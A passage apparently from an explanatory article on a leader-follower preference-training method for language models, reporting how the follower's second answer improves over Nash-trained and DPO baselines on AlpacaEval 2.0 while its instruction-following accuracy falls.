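The leader is about as good as a Nash-trained model, and the gain comes from the follower's second attempt. A second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain, because a Nash-trained model asked to improve its own answers succeeded only 49% of the time. The follower also improved on answers from models it had not trained with. The preference model that supplied the training signal judged these comparisons, so they do not show how satisfied any minority of real users would be.

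A larger run started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate was 35% for the leader, 45% for the follower and 33% for a model trained from the same starting point with direct preference optimisation. But on a test of following explicit instructions, the follower's accuracy was 62%, against 72% for the leader. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer context may be the cause. The method does not yet use anything the user says between the two answers, although that information would show whether the user belongs to the majority.
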